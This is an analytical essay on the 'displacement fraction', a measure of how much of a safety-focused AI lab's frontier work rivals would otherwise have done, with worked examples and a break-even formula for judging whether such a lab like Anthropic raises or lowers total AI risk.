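# How the Case for a Safety-Focused AI Lab Depends on What Rivals Would Do Without It

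## What the displacement fraction measures

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Models improve with more training data, better algorithms and, above all, more computing power, which now costs so much that only a handful of companies can keep up. Many of the people who do this work think it is dangerous. A system much more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never meant to give it, or help somebody build a biological weapon, and nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably.

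A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier AI and says it does so to reduce AI risk. People who fear a technology normally campaign against it or study it from outside. The argument for building it instead depends heavily on a guess that others would do the work anyway, probably with less care. The displacement fraction measures how much of the lab's work others would have done without it.

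### Anthropic's founding argument

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies building frontier models mostly on grounds of research method. It argues that safety research makes little headway without experiments on real systems, and that small models are poor stand-ins for large ones. Some of the worst problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company's examples of such methods are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how a method holds up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

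Renting another company's model wouldn't be enough because, according to a footnote, interpretability (working out what a model computes internally), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require a lab to develop its own systems.

That argument is about what a lab can learn, so it could hold even if all of the lab's work added to what rivals would do anyway. But the downside would then be greater, and Anthropic recognized this. It promised to try hard to keep its safety work from speeding the deployment of dangerous systems, while also refusing to let caution leave safety researchers with models well behind the best ones. Its remedies at the time were fairly modest. It generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when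 the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

The premise about rivals is prominent in a later document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It describes the company's strategy as a "calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it says, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The document also ties the mission to commercial success, which pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This gives the company a reason to do much more frontier work than research alone would need. Near the end, the document concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution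 and less commercial pressure.

Carlsmith (2025), one of that document's two lead authors, had already stated the premise more starkly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which explains his move from a philanthropic funder to the company. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) currently justify the risk of building it. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that people can give bad versions of this argument, for instance when they mainly want to be part of the action.

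### Definition and a small case

The displacement fraction (*d*) is the amount of rivals' frontier activity that the lab's existence prevents, divided by the lab's own frontier activity. Frontier activity means work that advances or deploys the most capable AI systems, including research, training runs and releases. Rivals are everyone else who does such work, including companies that would exist only if the lab did not.

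Working it out means comparing two worlds over the same stretch of time. Let *F* stand for the lab's frontier activity, *R₁* for rivals' activity in the world with the lab, and *R₀* for rivals' activity in the world without it. Then

*d* = (*R₀* − *R₁*) / *F*

Suppose the lab does 10 units of frontier work, and rivals do 94 units with the lab present but would have done 100 without it. The lab displaces 6 units of rivals' work, so the displacement fraction *d* is 6/10 = 0.6. Total frontier activity is 104 units with the lab and 100 without it, so the lab adds 4 units. In general, a lab that does *F* units of frontier work adds (1 − *d*) × *F*.

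Outsiders could in principle measure *F* and *R₁*, given enough access to company records. Nobody can measure *R₀*, because it describes what would have happened without the lab, so any estimate of *d* depends on an estimate of *R₀*.

The displacement fraction can also depend on the unit used to measure frontier activity. In 2022, after Anthropic had trained Claude but before it released it, a count of public releases would have put the company's frontier activity at zero, while a measure of computing power would have put it well above that. Since the purpose is to track how soon dangerous systems arrive, an ideal unit would give more weight to work that moves the frontier than to a near-copy of something rivals already have. No such unit is readily available, so an estimate has to use something countable, such as computing power or spending, and these may give different answers.

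### More activity and worse conduct

Frontier activity adds to risk partly because more of it brings dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare. This added risk is the acceleration cost. The value of a delay depends on what people would do with the time. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably benefit even a selfish person who cares only about the near term, because it would give people time to understand safety better. Someone who expects safety research to make no progress in those years would estimate a lower acceleration cost.

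The other part is conduct risk, which depends on how carefully a developer trains, secures and releases its systems, for a given amount of activity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives many examples of careful conduct, such as filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, defences against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and monitoring of the AI systems the company uses internally. Two developers could run training programmes of the same size and differ on all of these.

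The displacement fraction is about amounts only. It carries no information about who is more careful. But it does determine what careful conduct can accomplish, and this is where the calculated bet gets interesting. Go back to the lab with 10 units of work. If *d* = 1, its arrival removes 10 units of rivals' work and puts 10 units of its own in their place, so the world gets the same amount of frontier activity with some of it in safer hands. If *d* = 0, no work changes hands at all. The careless developers do everything they would have done, and the careful lab's work comes on top, bringing a conduct risk of its own that may be small but isn't zero. Keeping ground from less careful developers reduces risk only so far as the lab actually keeps ground from them. (The lab may also do good through its research, example and policy influence, which is a separate entry in the accounts.)

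Anthropic's own policy now takes total risk into account. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, on the grounds that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers. That is a good reason to look at totals, but it also means that a good safety record doesn't excuse a lab that adds a lot to the total.

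### The end points, and values outside them

The fixed-slot assumption is that the frontier has a set number of places, so *d* = 1 and others would have done everything the lab does if it didn't exist. A sold-out chip factory is about the closest real example, because whoever buys the last batch leaves another buyer without chips. The additive assumption is that *d* = 0, meaning that all of the lab's work adds to what others do. That would fit a lab that hired engineers from other fields, raised money from investors who would never have backed a competitor, and didn't change what its competitors did.

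Short arguments about AI labs tend to rely on one of these assumptions, usually without stating it. "Anthropic advanced AI capabilities, so it made things worse" works only if rivals wouldn't have made most of the same advances. "Someone would have built it anyway, so no harm done" depends on something close to the fixed slot.

Even "coming regardless" is ambiguous. It could mean that rivals will do their own work whatever the lab does. Read strictly, that makes *R₀* equal to *R₁*, so *d* is 0. Or it could mean that rivals would do the *lab's* work if the lab didn't, which pushes *d* towards 1. Powerful AI is coming regardless on both readings, but the lab avoids bringing it closer only on the second. Carlsmith's wording is more exact, because "instead" fits only the second reading.

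The fraction can also be negative. If the lab does 10 units and its arrival leads rivals to do 3 more than they otherwise would, then *d* = −0.3 and the total rises by 13.

The displacement fraction, *d*, is above 1 when a lab removes more frontier work from its rivals than it does itself. Suppose a new lab hires 100 people away from frontier work at other companies, which replace only 30 of them. Those companies lose 70 researcher-years of frontier work. The new lab assigns 50 of the recruits to frontier models and 50 to safety research, so *d* = 70/50 = 1.4 and the world's frontier activity falls by 20 researcher-years. This depends on all the recruits having done frontier work before, because hiring people who were already doing safety research takes no frontier work away from rivals. A lab could also raise *d* above 1 by helping to pass a rule that slows all developers, if the rule wouldn't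 have passed without the lab's help.

### Replacement odds, jobs and market share

The value of *d* depends on how much frontier work others would do without the lab, not just on whether another company would take its place. It matches the probability of a substitute company appearing in one special case, where the substitute would do exactly as much frontier work as the lab or none at all, and nobody else would change their plans. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a substitute appears, but it would do only 4 units of work where the lab does 10. The expected value of *d* is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *d* can also be higher than the probability of a substitute. Amazon has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and one can reasonably doubt that any other start-up of the time would have been good enough to attract that money. But *d* could be high even without another start-up, because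 OpenAI and Google could have hired the staff and bought the chips themselves.

An employee's replaceability involves a different comparison, between what a lab gets done with that person and what it would get done with the next person on its hiring list. An ordinary engineer might be 95 percent replaceable at a lab whose *d* is 0, and a founder might be irreplaceable at a lab whose rivals would have done all of its work. Carlsmith separates a lab's effect from an employee's in his own decision. He thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he says that view isn't decisive for whether he should work there. He also says he knows safety researchers who do good inside institutions he thinks much more likely to be harmful. As a first approximation, he expects an employee to strengthen whatever the institution is already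 doing, though a particular person's work can push the other way.

Market share doesn't determine *d*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's share filing that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Revenue measures the lab's size, but not who would have served its customers otherwise, or whether anyone would. Suppose a lab does 30 units of frontier work and its rivals do 70, so its share is 30 percent. With that same share, *d* is 0 if rivals would have done 70 units without the lab, 0.5 if they would have done 85, and 1 if they would have done 100.

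A rival's sales and its frontier work can move in opposite directions. Mowshowitz calls that quarter's growth disappointing and attributes it partly to a weak period for Anthropic's models and a strong one for OpenAI's, which suggests that customers switch between labs and that a lab may well take sales from its rivals. But a rival that loses customers might train its next model sooner to win them back, in which case the lab has displaced some revenue but no frontier activity.

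### Which world without the lab?

Someone judging Anthropic should compare the actual world with one in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and perhaps others carry on without it, because those two would have been at the frontier in any case. In online arguments, critics point to the models Anthropic has built and the progress it has sped up. Its defenders reply that the critics are comparing it with a world in which nobody builds such models.

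The reply is right about the comparison, but it proves less about *d* than it may seem to. OpenAI exists in both worlds, so any work it would do in both cancels out of the calculation. If rivals do 100 units of work with or without the lab, the world without it is far from empty, but *d* is still 0. The defender needs evidence that OpenAI, Google or someone else would have done *more* without Anthropic.

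The size of *d* depends on what Anthropic's founders and staff would have done if the company didn't exist. According to Anthropic, several members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with size and data, and the same team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have gone on building large models there, and that work would count towards *R₀*, making *d* larger. If they had left to do safety research at a university or to work on AI policy, *R₀* would not include their labour, and *d* would be smaller. An estimate of *d* that doesn't specify what they would have done leaves out one of the larger terms.

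Carlsmith makes the comparison informally, imagining the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the one without it. He was about to join the company when he wrote this and has since said he will accept its shares, so his conclusion should get somewhat less weight, but his caveats are useful either way. One caveat is that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's current staff might otherwise be doing. Another is that it may be misleading because Anthropic has drawn in so much of the safety community's talent. Many of its safety researchers would be working elsewhere if the company didn't exist, but it is easy to imagine them disappearing along with it. Where they would go matters mainly for the lab's safety benefit, while *d* depends directly on where its capabilities researchers would go.

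A larger change of baseline removes several labs at once. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* is an imagined history with no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, still happens, and Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the later work. But investment starts far more slowly, and steps such as buying up graphics chips and refitting data centres come years later than in reality. Because this is fiction, it isn't evidence of how AI would have gone, but it illustrates how a group of labs can have a much lower displacement fraction than any of its members.

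In a made-up example, three labs each do 10 units of work. If any one of them did not exist, the other two and the rest of the industry would together do 9 more units. Each lab therefore has a *d* of 0.9 and adds only 1 unit by existing. If none of the three existed, the rest of the industry would again do 9 more units, because that is all it can manage. The group's *d* is therefore 9/30, or 0.3, and the three labs together add 21 units, while their individual effects sum to only 3. Each lab's effect looks small on its own because the other labs would help replace its work.

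Asking what would happen if an existing lab stopped is also different from asking what would have happened if it had never existed. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace. That warning is about an existing lab stopping, and by then the lab may have changed its rivals in ways that closing won't undo.

### Over how many years?

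If a rival would have done the lab's work later, *d* depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose a lab does 10 units of frontier work every year. Rivals do none of this work, but without the lab they would have done all of it, each piece a year later.

| Years counted | Lab's work (*F*) | Rivals' work prevented | *d* | Activity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
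| 3 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 10 |

The lab looks purely additive over one year and close to the fixed slot over five. Over twenty years, *d* would be 0.95. A critic quoting the one-year figure and a founder quoting the five-year figure could both be describing the same lab accurately.

The last column stays at 10 units because the world is always that far ahead of where it would have been, which in this example is one year of the lab's work. The fraction rises only because the lab's total output grows while the head start doesn't. So *d* can be high over a long period even if dangerous systems arrive a full year early, and averaging over a longer period doesn't reduce the harm from that acceleration. Anyone using *d* to judge a lab should convert it into an amount of activity or a length of time before deciding that the effect is small.

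For the acceleration cost, *d* should be measured over roughly the time from the lab's founding until dangerous systems arrive, since preparation has to happen before then. Nobody knows that date in advance. In 2023 Anthropic said only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was greater than 10 percent. If dangerous systems arrive in the third year of the example, the right figure for *d* is 0.67, and the work that rivals would have done in years four and five does not affect whether anyone was ready.

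## The break-even fraction

The displacement fraction, *d*, measures amounts of work, but a verdict on a lab has to be about risk. Reaching one requires estimates of how dangerous the lab's own work is, how dangerous the same work would be in its rivals' hands, and how much good the lab does in other ways. With those estimates, one can usually find the break-even fraction, *d*\*, the value of *d* at which the lab makes no difference to total risk. The lab lowers risk if *d* is above *d*\* and raises it if *d* is below.

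### Deriving the formula

The risk from the lab's own activity is its acceleration cost, *A*, plus its conduct risk. Call the sum *L*:

*L* = *A* + the lab's conduct risk

Now imagine the lab's rivals doing the same amount of work. It would bring dangerous systems closer by just as much, so *A* stays the same, but the rivals may be less careful. Call their sum *R*:

*R* = *A* + the rivals' conduct risk

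(*R* is a risk, whereas *R₀* and *R₁* were amounts of work.) The lab displaces only a fraction *d* of that work, so it removes *d* × *R* of risk. It removes a further amount, the safety benefit *B*, through its research, its example and its influence on policy. Everything else the rivals do happens in both worlds and cancels out. That leaves

net risk = *L* − *dR* − *B*

At break-even the net risk is zero, so *dR* = *L* − *B*, and

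*d*\* = (*L* − *B*) / *R*

This is simple arithmetic, not a result from the literature on AI races. It assumes that risk is linear, so each unit of work adds the same risk however much is already going on; that all frontier activity is of one type; and that rivals are passive, losing the work the lab displaces but otherwise carrying on as before. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the errors are easier to judge with some numbers.

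*R* describes how rivals would behave in the world *without* the lab, since that is where the displaced work takes place. If the lab's example makes rivals more careful, the improvement belongs in *B*, and *R* does not change, so the improvement is not counted twice.

### A worked example

Suppose the lab's work adds 5 points of risk through acceleration and 2.5 through conduct, and its safety benefit is 1 point. If rivals did the same work, it would also add 5 points through acceleration, but 5 through conduct, because they are half as careful. Then *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10 and *d*\* = (7.5 − 1)/10 = 0.65.

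These numbers are invented, and the risk point is an arbitrary unit. Multiplying every input by ten would leave *d*\* at 0.65, because the break-even fraction depends only on their ratios.

The net risk has two parts, acceleration and conduct. Only a fraction (1 − *d*) of the lab's activity is extra, so acceleration contributes (1 − *d*) × *A*. Conduct contributes the lab's own conduct risk minus *d* times the rivals' conduct risk.

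| *d* | Acceleration | Conduct | Safety benefit | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +2.5 | −1 | +6.5 |
| 0.2 | +4 | +1.5 | −1 | +4.5 |
| 0.4 | +3 | +0.5 | −1 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | 0 | −1 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0.65 | +1.75 | −0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

The conduct column changes sign at *d* = 0.5. A lab that is twice as careful as its rivals reduces the world's conduct risk only if it displaces rival work equal to more than half its own volume. Below that point, the lab adds more risk through its own work than it prevents by displacing its rivals' work.

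On these figures, the lab in the earlier example, which did 10 units of work and had a *d* of 0.6, would raise total risk by half a point. It would do so even though most of its work displaces rivals' work, it is twice as careful as they are, and its research does some good.

Each increase of 0.1 in *d* lowers net risk by a tenth of *R*, which is 1 point here. A mistake about *d* therefore matters more when the rivals' work is more dangerous.

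### Changing one input at a time

Rearranging the formula makes its behaviour easier to follow:

*d*\* = 1 − (rivals' conduct risk − lab's conduct risk + *B*) / *R*

The bracket contains the lab's advantages, its extra carefulness and its safety benefit, which total 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 points in the example. Dividing by an *R* of 10 gives 0.35, so displacement can fall 0.35 below full before the lab starts to do harm.

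| Change from the worked example | *L* | *R* | *B* | *d*\* | Net risk at *d* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Acceleration cost is 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 1 | 0.77 | +1.75 |
| Acceleration cost is 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | −1.75 |
| Safety benefit is 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.45 | −2 |
| Lab is no more careful than rivals | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | +2.5 |
| Lab has no conduct risk at all | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.40 | −2.5 |
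| Rivals' conduct risk is 10 | 7.5 | 15 | 1 | 0.43 | −3.25 |

Doubling the harm from acceleration adds 5 points to both *L* and *R*. At *d* = 0.65, the lab displaces only 65 percent of the points added to *R*, so 1.75 of the points added to *L* are not offset. The lab's advantages are still worth 3.5 points but must now make up for more acceleration, so the break-even fraction rises to about 0.77. People who worry most about speed should therefore require the most displacement before they approve of a safety-motivated lab.

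The harm from acceleration depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this with an economic model of labs that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Delay can help because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes later, stronger models less dangerous. The model adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard. In the main scenario, where three racing labs run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, one more month of delay cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083. In a milder scenario with a 25 percent risk, the same month cuts it by only 0.017.

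The acceleration cost could even be negative. If nobody learned anything from safety research, going slower would only expose Gan's labs to dangerous systems for more months. With *A* = −1 in the worked example, the break-even fraction falls to 0.125. I doubt many people at safety-motivated labs would accept that premise, though, since it implies that their safety research is worthless.

Raising the safety benefit from 1 to 3 lowers the numerator by 2 points and doesn't change *R*, so *d*\* drops from 0.65 to 0.45. The safety benefit includes only what wouldn't happen without the lab, because the lab removes no risk by doing research that others would have done anyway.

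If the lab is no more careful than its rivals, its only remaining advantage is the 1 point of safety benefit, and *d*\* rises to 0.9. Without that benefit, *d*\* is exactly 1, so the lab can at best break even. Samin puts this case to Anthropic's supporters in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asking what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. If the two companies' systems are equally deadly, *L* equals *R*, and "slightly before" is the acceleration that remains whenever *d* is below 1. A supporter has to reply that Anthropic's systems are less likely to kill everyone, or that its research makes everyone's systems safer.

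Even a lab with no conduct risk needs a *d* of 0.4, because its work still brings dangerous systems closer. Doubling rivals' conduct risk to 10 has about the same effect, lowering *d*\* to 0.43, because each piece of work the lab displaces would have been more dangerous. The case for founding a safety-motivated lab therefore gets stronger as its competitors get more reckless, and weaker if they become safer for reasons unrelated to the lab.

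The lab's size matters if its safety benefit doesn't grow with it. If *B* stays at 1 and the lab is a tenth of the size, *L* is 0.75. That is less than *B*, so the lab lowers risk even if it displaces nothing. If the lab is instead ten times bigger, *L* is 75, *R* is 100 and *d*\* is 0.74. As the lab grows further, *d*\* approaches *L*/*R*, or 0.75, and the safety benefit hardly affects it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude argues that commercial success pays for research and brings influence, in which case *B* would grow too. If it grew in proportion, *d*\* would stay at 0.65. If it didn't, a lab could justify its founding by what it learns from a modest amount of frontier work and then do fifty times as much without a matching gain in safety.

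### When the fraction decides the verdict

For some combinations of inputs, no value of *d* between 0 and 1 changes the answer.

If *B* is at least as large as *L*, the lab's separate benefits offset all the risk from its own activity, so it does not raise risk at any *d* from 0 to 1. Any displacement reduces risk further. In the worked example, this takes a safety benefit of 7.5 points. That is large next to 1, but the benefit can come from making the whole industry safer. With *d* = 0.6, rivals still do 94 units of work, which carry 47 points of conduct risk. Cutting that risk by 16 percent would be worth 7.5 points. One company would need a lot of influence to do this, but a lab that helped pass a strong safety law might.

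If *L* − *B* is larger than *R*, the lab raises risk at every *d* from 0 to 1. *A* appears in both *L* and *R*, so it cancels out, and the condition holds only when the lab's conduct risk exceeds its rivals' by more than *B*. A critic therefore can't show that the lab raises risk at every *d* just by arguing that faster AI progress is extremely dangerous. However large *A* is, the break-even fraction is at most 1 for a lab that is at least as careful as its rivals and has a safety benefit of zero or more. The fraction may be so close to 1 that no real lab would reach it, but arguing this requires a claim about *d*.

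*B* can be negative, which gives critics another argument that the lab raises risk. A lab's reputation for safety might reassure politicians who would otherwise have regulated the industry, and the harm from losing those regulations could outweigh the benefit of the lab's research. In the worked example, the lab would raise risk at every *d* from 0 to 1 only if *B* were below −2.5.

Between these extremes (in the example, any *B* from −2.5 up to 7.5), whether the lab adds or removes risk depends on the displacement fraction, *d*. Two people could agree on every risk estimate in the worked example and still disagree about the lab. If one thinks *d* is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.8, the first would conclude that the lab adds 1.5 points of risk and the second that it removes 1.5.

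Values of *d* outside the usual range can reverse the first two verdicts. A lab with *d*\* = 1.15 still lowers risk if it takes so many researchers off frontier work that its *d* is 1.4. A lab with *L* = 7.5 and *B* = 8 raises risk by half a point if its *d* is −0.1.

A company's decision to enter the race is weak evidence that its *d* is above *d*\*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

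The same thing can happen to a lab with mixed motives. Suppose the founders in the worked example would accept 2 extra points of risk for the money, the excitement and the chance to shape history. They would start the lab at any *d* above 0.45. If *d* is between 0.45 and 0.65, their lab raises risk, though they may well believe they founded it for safety.

### How far to trust the formula

Linearity is a reasonable approximation for a lab that is a small part of a big industry. It gets much worse when the lab is one of only a few. In Gan's main scenario, two racing labs carry a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, three carry 75 percent, and four or five carry 81 percent. The third lab adds 22 percentage points, the fourth adds 6 and the fifth adds nothing. (These are calculations for an illustrative scenario, and Gan doesn't offer them as estimates of the actual risk.)

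Part of that flattening occurs because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Cumulative hazards can be added without hitting that limit, so they are a better unit for risk points. Even in that unit, risk still doesn't rise in a straight line. The third lab adds about 0.63, the fourth about 0.30 and the fifth nothing. By then each lab is already putting 95 percent of its computing power into making models more capable, the most the scenario allows.

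The value of a delay also depends on how fast the labs are moving. An extra month cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083 at racing speed, but by only 0.0025 at the far slower pace the labs would choose jointly. An estimate of *A* made for an all-out race would therefore be far too high for a cautious industry.

Entry might also do a fixed amount of harm, because even a tiny new lab adds one more competitor. If that harm is 2 points, the lab in the worked example needs a *d* of 0.85 instead of 0.65. For a lab four times as large, with four times the safety benefit, the same 2 points raise *d*\* only to 0.70. The case for small labs would then be weaker than the basic formula implies, which weakens the earlier point about a modest lab with valuable research.

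Treating all frontier activity as one type can hide an increase in risk. Gan's labs start out with 50 percent of their computing power going to capability research, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research, and only the capability research brings stronger models closer. Suppose half of a lab's 10 units is research and half is serving customers, and that research accounts for 9 of the 10 points in *R*. The lab displaces 4 of the 5 units of customer service but only 2.5 of the 5 units of research. Its overall *d* is 6.5/10 = 0.65, so it seems to break even. But the displaced work would have carried only 5.3 points of risk, not 6.5, so the lab raises total risk by 1.2 points. A lab that is much better at winning customers than at reducing its rivals' research could easily be in this position. If the data are good enough, it is better to estimate *d* separately for each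 type of work.

The basic formula's least realistic assumption may be that rivals don't react to a new lab. When a third lab joins two others in Gan's scenario, the first two raise their research from 11 to 50 percent of their computing power. In that model, every new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead consider a fixed pool of resources and find that splitting it among more firms still makes catastrophe more likely, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. In resource terms, this resembles the fixed-slot assumption, under which the formula most favors a careful lab. The formula leaves out the harm a new lab does by provoking such reactions.

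Rivals can also react in ways that help. In the same model, competitors slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, and UChicago News reports that a government project designed to put safety first could have a similar effect. Because the basic formula leaves out rivals' reactions, it probably overstates the case for a lab that visibly races and may understate the case for one that can prove its restraint.

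### A guess from a forum

Hardly anyone states numbers that could go into this formula, but one exchange comes close. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on understanding the inner workings of AI models. In a thread about it on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, one reader asked others to score the leading AI companies by their influence on the future for each dollar they spend. The worst company would get −100, one half as bad would get −50, and one that did good would get a positive score.

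One commenter's median guess was that if an average company is at −100, Anthropic is at −75. The commenter thought Anthropic makes things worse overall by increasing competition, but that a superintelligence it controlled would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by anybody else.

The simplest way to apply the scores is to treat them as risk per dollar of activity. Then *L* is 75, *R* is 100 and, with no separate safety benefit, *d*\* is 75/100 = 0.75. Anthropic would then lower risk if each dollar it spent prevented more than 75 cents of spending by average rivals.

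Setting *B* to zero is less harsh than it looks. Anthropic spends some of its dollars on safety research, so the score for its average dollar should already reflect what that research achieves. Subtracting that benefit separately would count it twice. The −100 presumably includes the rivals' safety research in the same way.

It is less clear whether the scores already take displacement into account. "Influence on the future" could well mean the difference a company makes compared with a world without it, and the remark about competition suggests that the commenter meant this at least partly. On that reading, −75 is already Anthropic's net effect, and comparing *d* with 0.75 would count displacement twice. The harm before displacement can be calculated if the commenter assumed the same *d* for every company. With a *d* of 0.5, an average company that does 100 points of harm after displacement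 must do 200 before it. Anthropic's harm before displacement would be 75 + 0.5 × 200 = 175, which makes *d*\* 175/200, or about 0.88. Any other shared value between 0 and 1 also gives a *d*\* of at least 0.75, so the simple translation, which gives 0.75, is the most favourable to Anthropic.

The translation also assumes that the displaced dollars would have come from average companies. If Anthropic mainly displaces spending at a company that scores −85, then *d*\* is 75/85, or 0.88 again. If that company scores −150, *d*\* is 0.5.

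The commenter's other figures don't fit the scores very neatly. The commenter estimates that most companies give safety about 10 percent of the care they should, and that Anthropic gives it about 15 percent. If risk were proportional to the missing care, the ratio of Anthropic's risk to theirs would be 85 to 90, for a *d*\* of about 0.94. There is no strong reason to think risk works that way, but the calculation shows that a loose sense that one lab is "somewhat better" can lead to quite different thresholds.

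The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50 percent, that Anthropic is the worst company in its actual consequences, because its safety work might create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation. In that case its score would be below −100, and *d*\* would be above 1 against an average rival. The median of −75 does not show how bad that case might be, and a judgement that accounts for the uncertainty would have to include it.

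The writer of a harsher reply in the thread on *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave Anthropic credit for some of its safety research but thought it did more damage than OpenAI in one respect, by drawing people who care about existential risk into commercial work and keeping them quiet. The writer expected every company's score to be negative, with uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude. A critic who thought Anthropic worse than OpenAI overall, per dollar, would put *d*\* above 1 for any OpenAI work that Anthropic displaced.

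Uncertainty on that scale needn't make *d*\* equally uncertain. Doubt about whether AI development is ten times more or less dangerous than it seems affects *L*, *B* and *R* together and mostly cancels out of the ratio, but doubt about how Anthropic differs from its rivals does not. If *R* is 100 and *L* − *B* could be anywhere from 25 to 225 (a factor of three either side of 75), then *d*\* could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and even a perfect measurement of *d* might not settle whether the lab lowers risk.

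## Safety benefits that would have happened anyway

People often defend a safety-motivated lab by saying that its models add little danger, because OpenAI or Google would have built something similar, and that its safety research does a lot of good. They are considering what rivals would have done when they estimate the harms, but not when they estimate the benefits. If OpenAI would have built similar models, it might also have done some of the safety research.

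The basic formula for the break-even fraction allows only for safety benefits that wouldn't exist without the lab. In practice, people tend to estimate *B* from what a lab has published or lobbied for, which is a gross figure. From here on, let *B* be that gross figure, and let *e* be the share of it that would have arisen without the lab. The lab gets credit for the rest, so

*d*\* = (*L* − (1 − *e*)*B*) / *R*

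where *L* is still the risk from the lab's own activity and *R* the risk from the same work in its rivals' hands.

In the earlier case with *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10 and a safety benefit of 3, *d*\* was 0.45, assuming *e* = 0. If others would have produced half of the benefit (*e* = 0.5), the lab's credit falls to 1.5 points and *d*\* rises to 0.6. At *e* = 1, *d*\* reaches 0.75, the same as for a lab that does no safety work.

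This can change whether the lab is judged to be good on balance. With *d* = 0.5, a defender who counts all 3 points of benefit gets a net risk of 7.5 − 5 − 3 = −0.5 and approves of the lab. With *e* = 0.5 as well, only 1.5 points of benefit count, and the net risk is 7.5 − 5 − 1.5 = +1. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting all the harm because the lab did it, but only half the research benefit because somebody else would have done the other half, which gives 7.5 − 1.5 = +6.

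### If the replacement were identical

Suppose that without the lab, an identical one would have done a share *d* of everything it does, with the same care, the same research and the same lobbying. The replacement is exactly as dangerous, so *R* = *L*. It also supplies the same share of the benefits as of the harms, so *e* = *d*. Then

net risk = *L* − *dL* − (1 − *d*)*B* = (1 − *d*)(*L* − *B*)

For any *d* below 1, the factor (1 − *d*) is positive, so the net risk has the same sign as *L* − *B*. With *L* = 7.5 and *B* = 3, the lab adds 4.5 points of risk at *d* = 0, 2.25 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.45 at *d* = 0.9. With *B* = 9, it removes 1.5, 0.75 and 0.15 points at the same values of *d*. At *d* = 1, the lab makes no difference. A founder who argues that "someone just like us would have done this" is therefore giving a reason to think the lab has a smaller effect on risk, but the argument can't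 turn an increase in risk into a reduction.

So the displacement fraction decides the sign only if the lab differs from what replaces it. Rearranging the general expression for net risk separates the possible differences:

net risk = (1 − *d*)(*L* − *B*) − *d*(*R* − *L*) − (*d* − *e*)*B*

The term *d*(*R* − *L*) is the gain from having a more careful developer do the displaced work. The term (*d* − *e*)*B* is the gain from safety benefits that are harder to replace than the lab's frontier activity. With *d* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, net risk is 1.8 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0, as expected at break-even. If *e* is higher than *d*, (*d* − *e*)*B* is negative and raises net risk, because others would have supplied more of the lab's safety work than of its frontier work.

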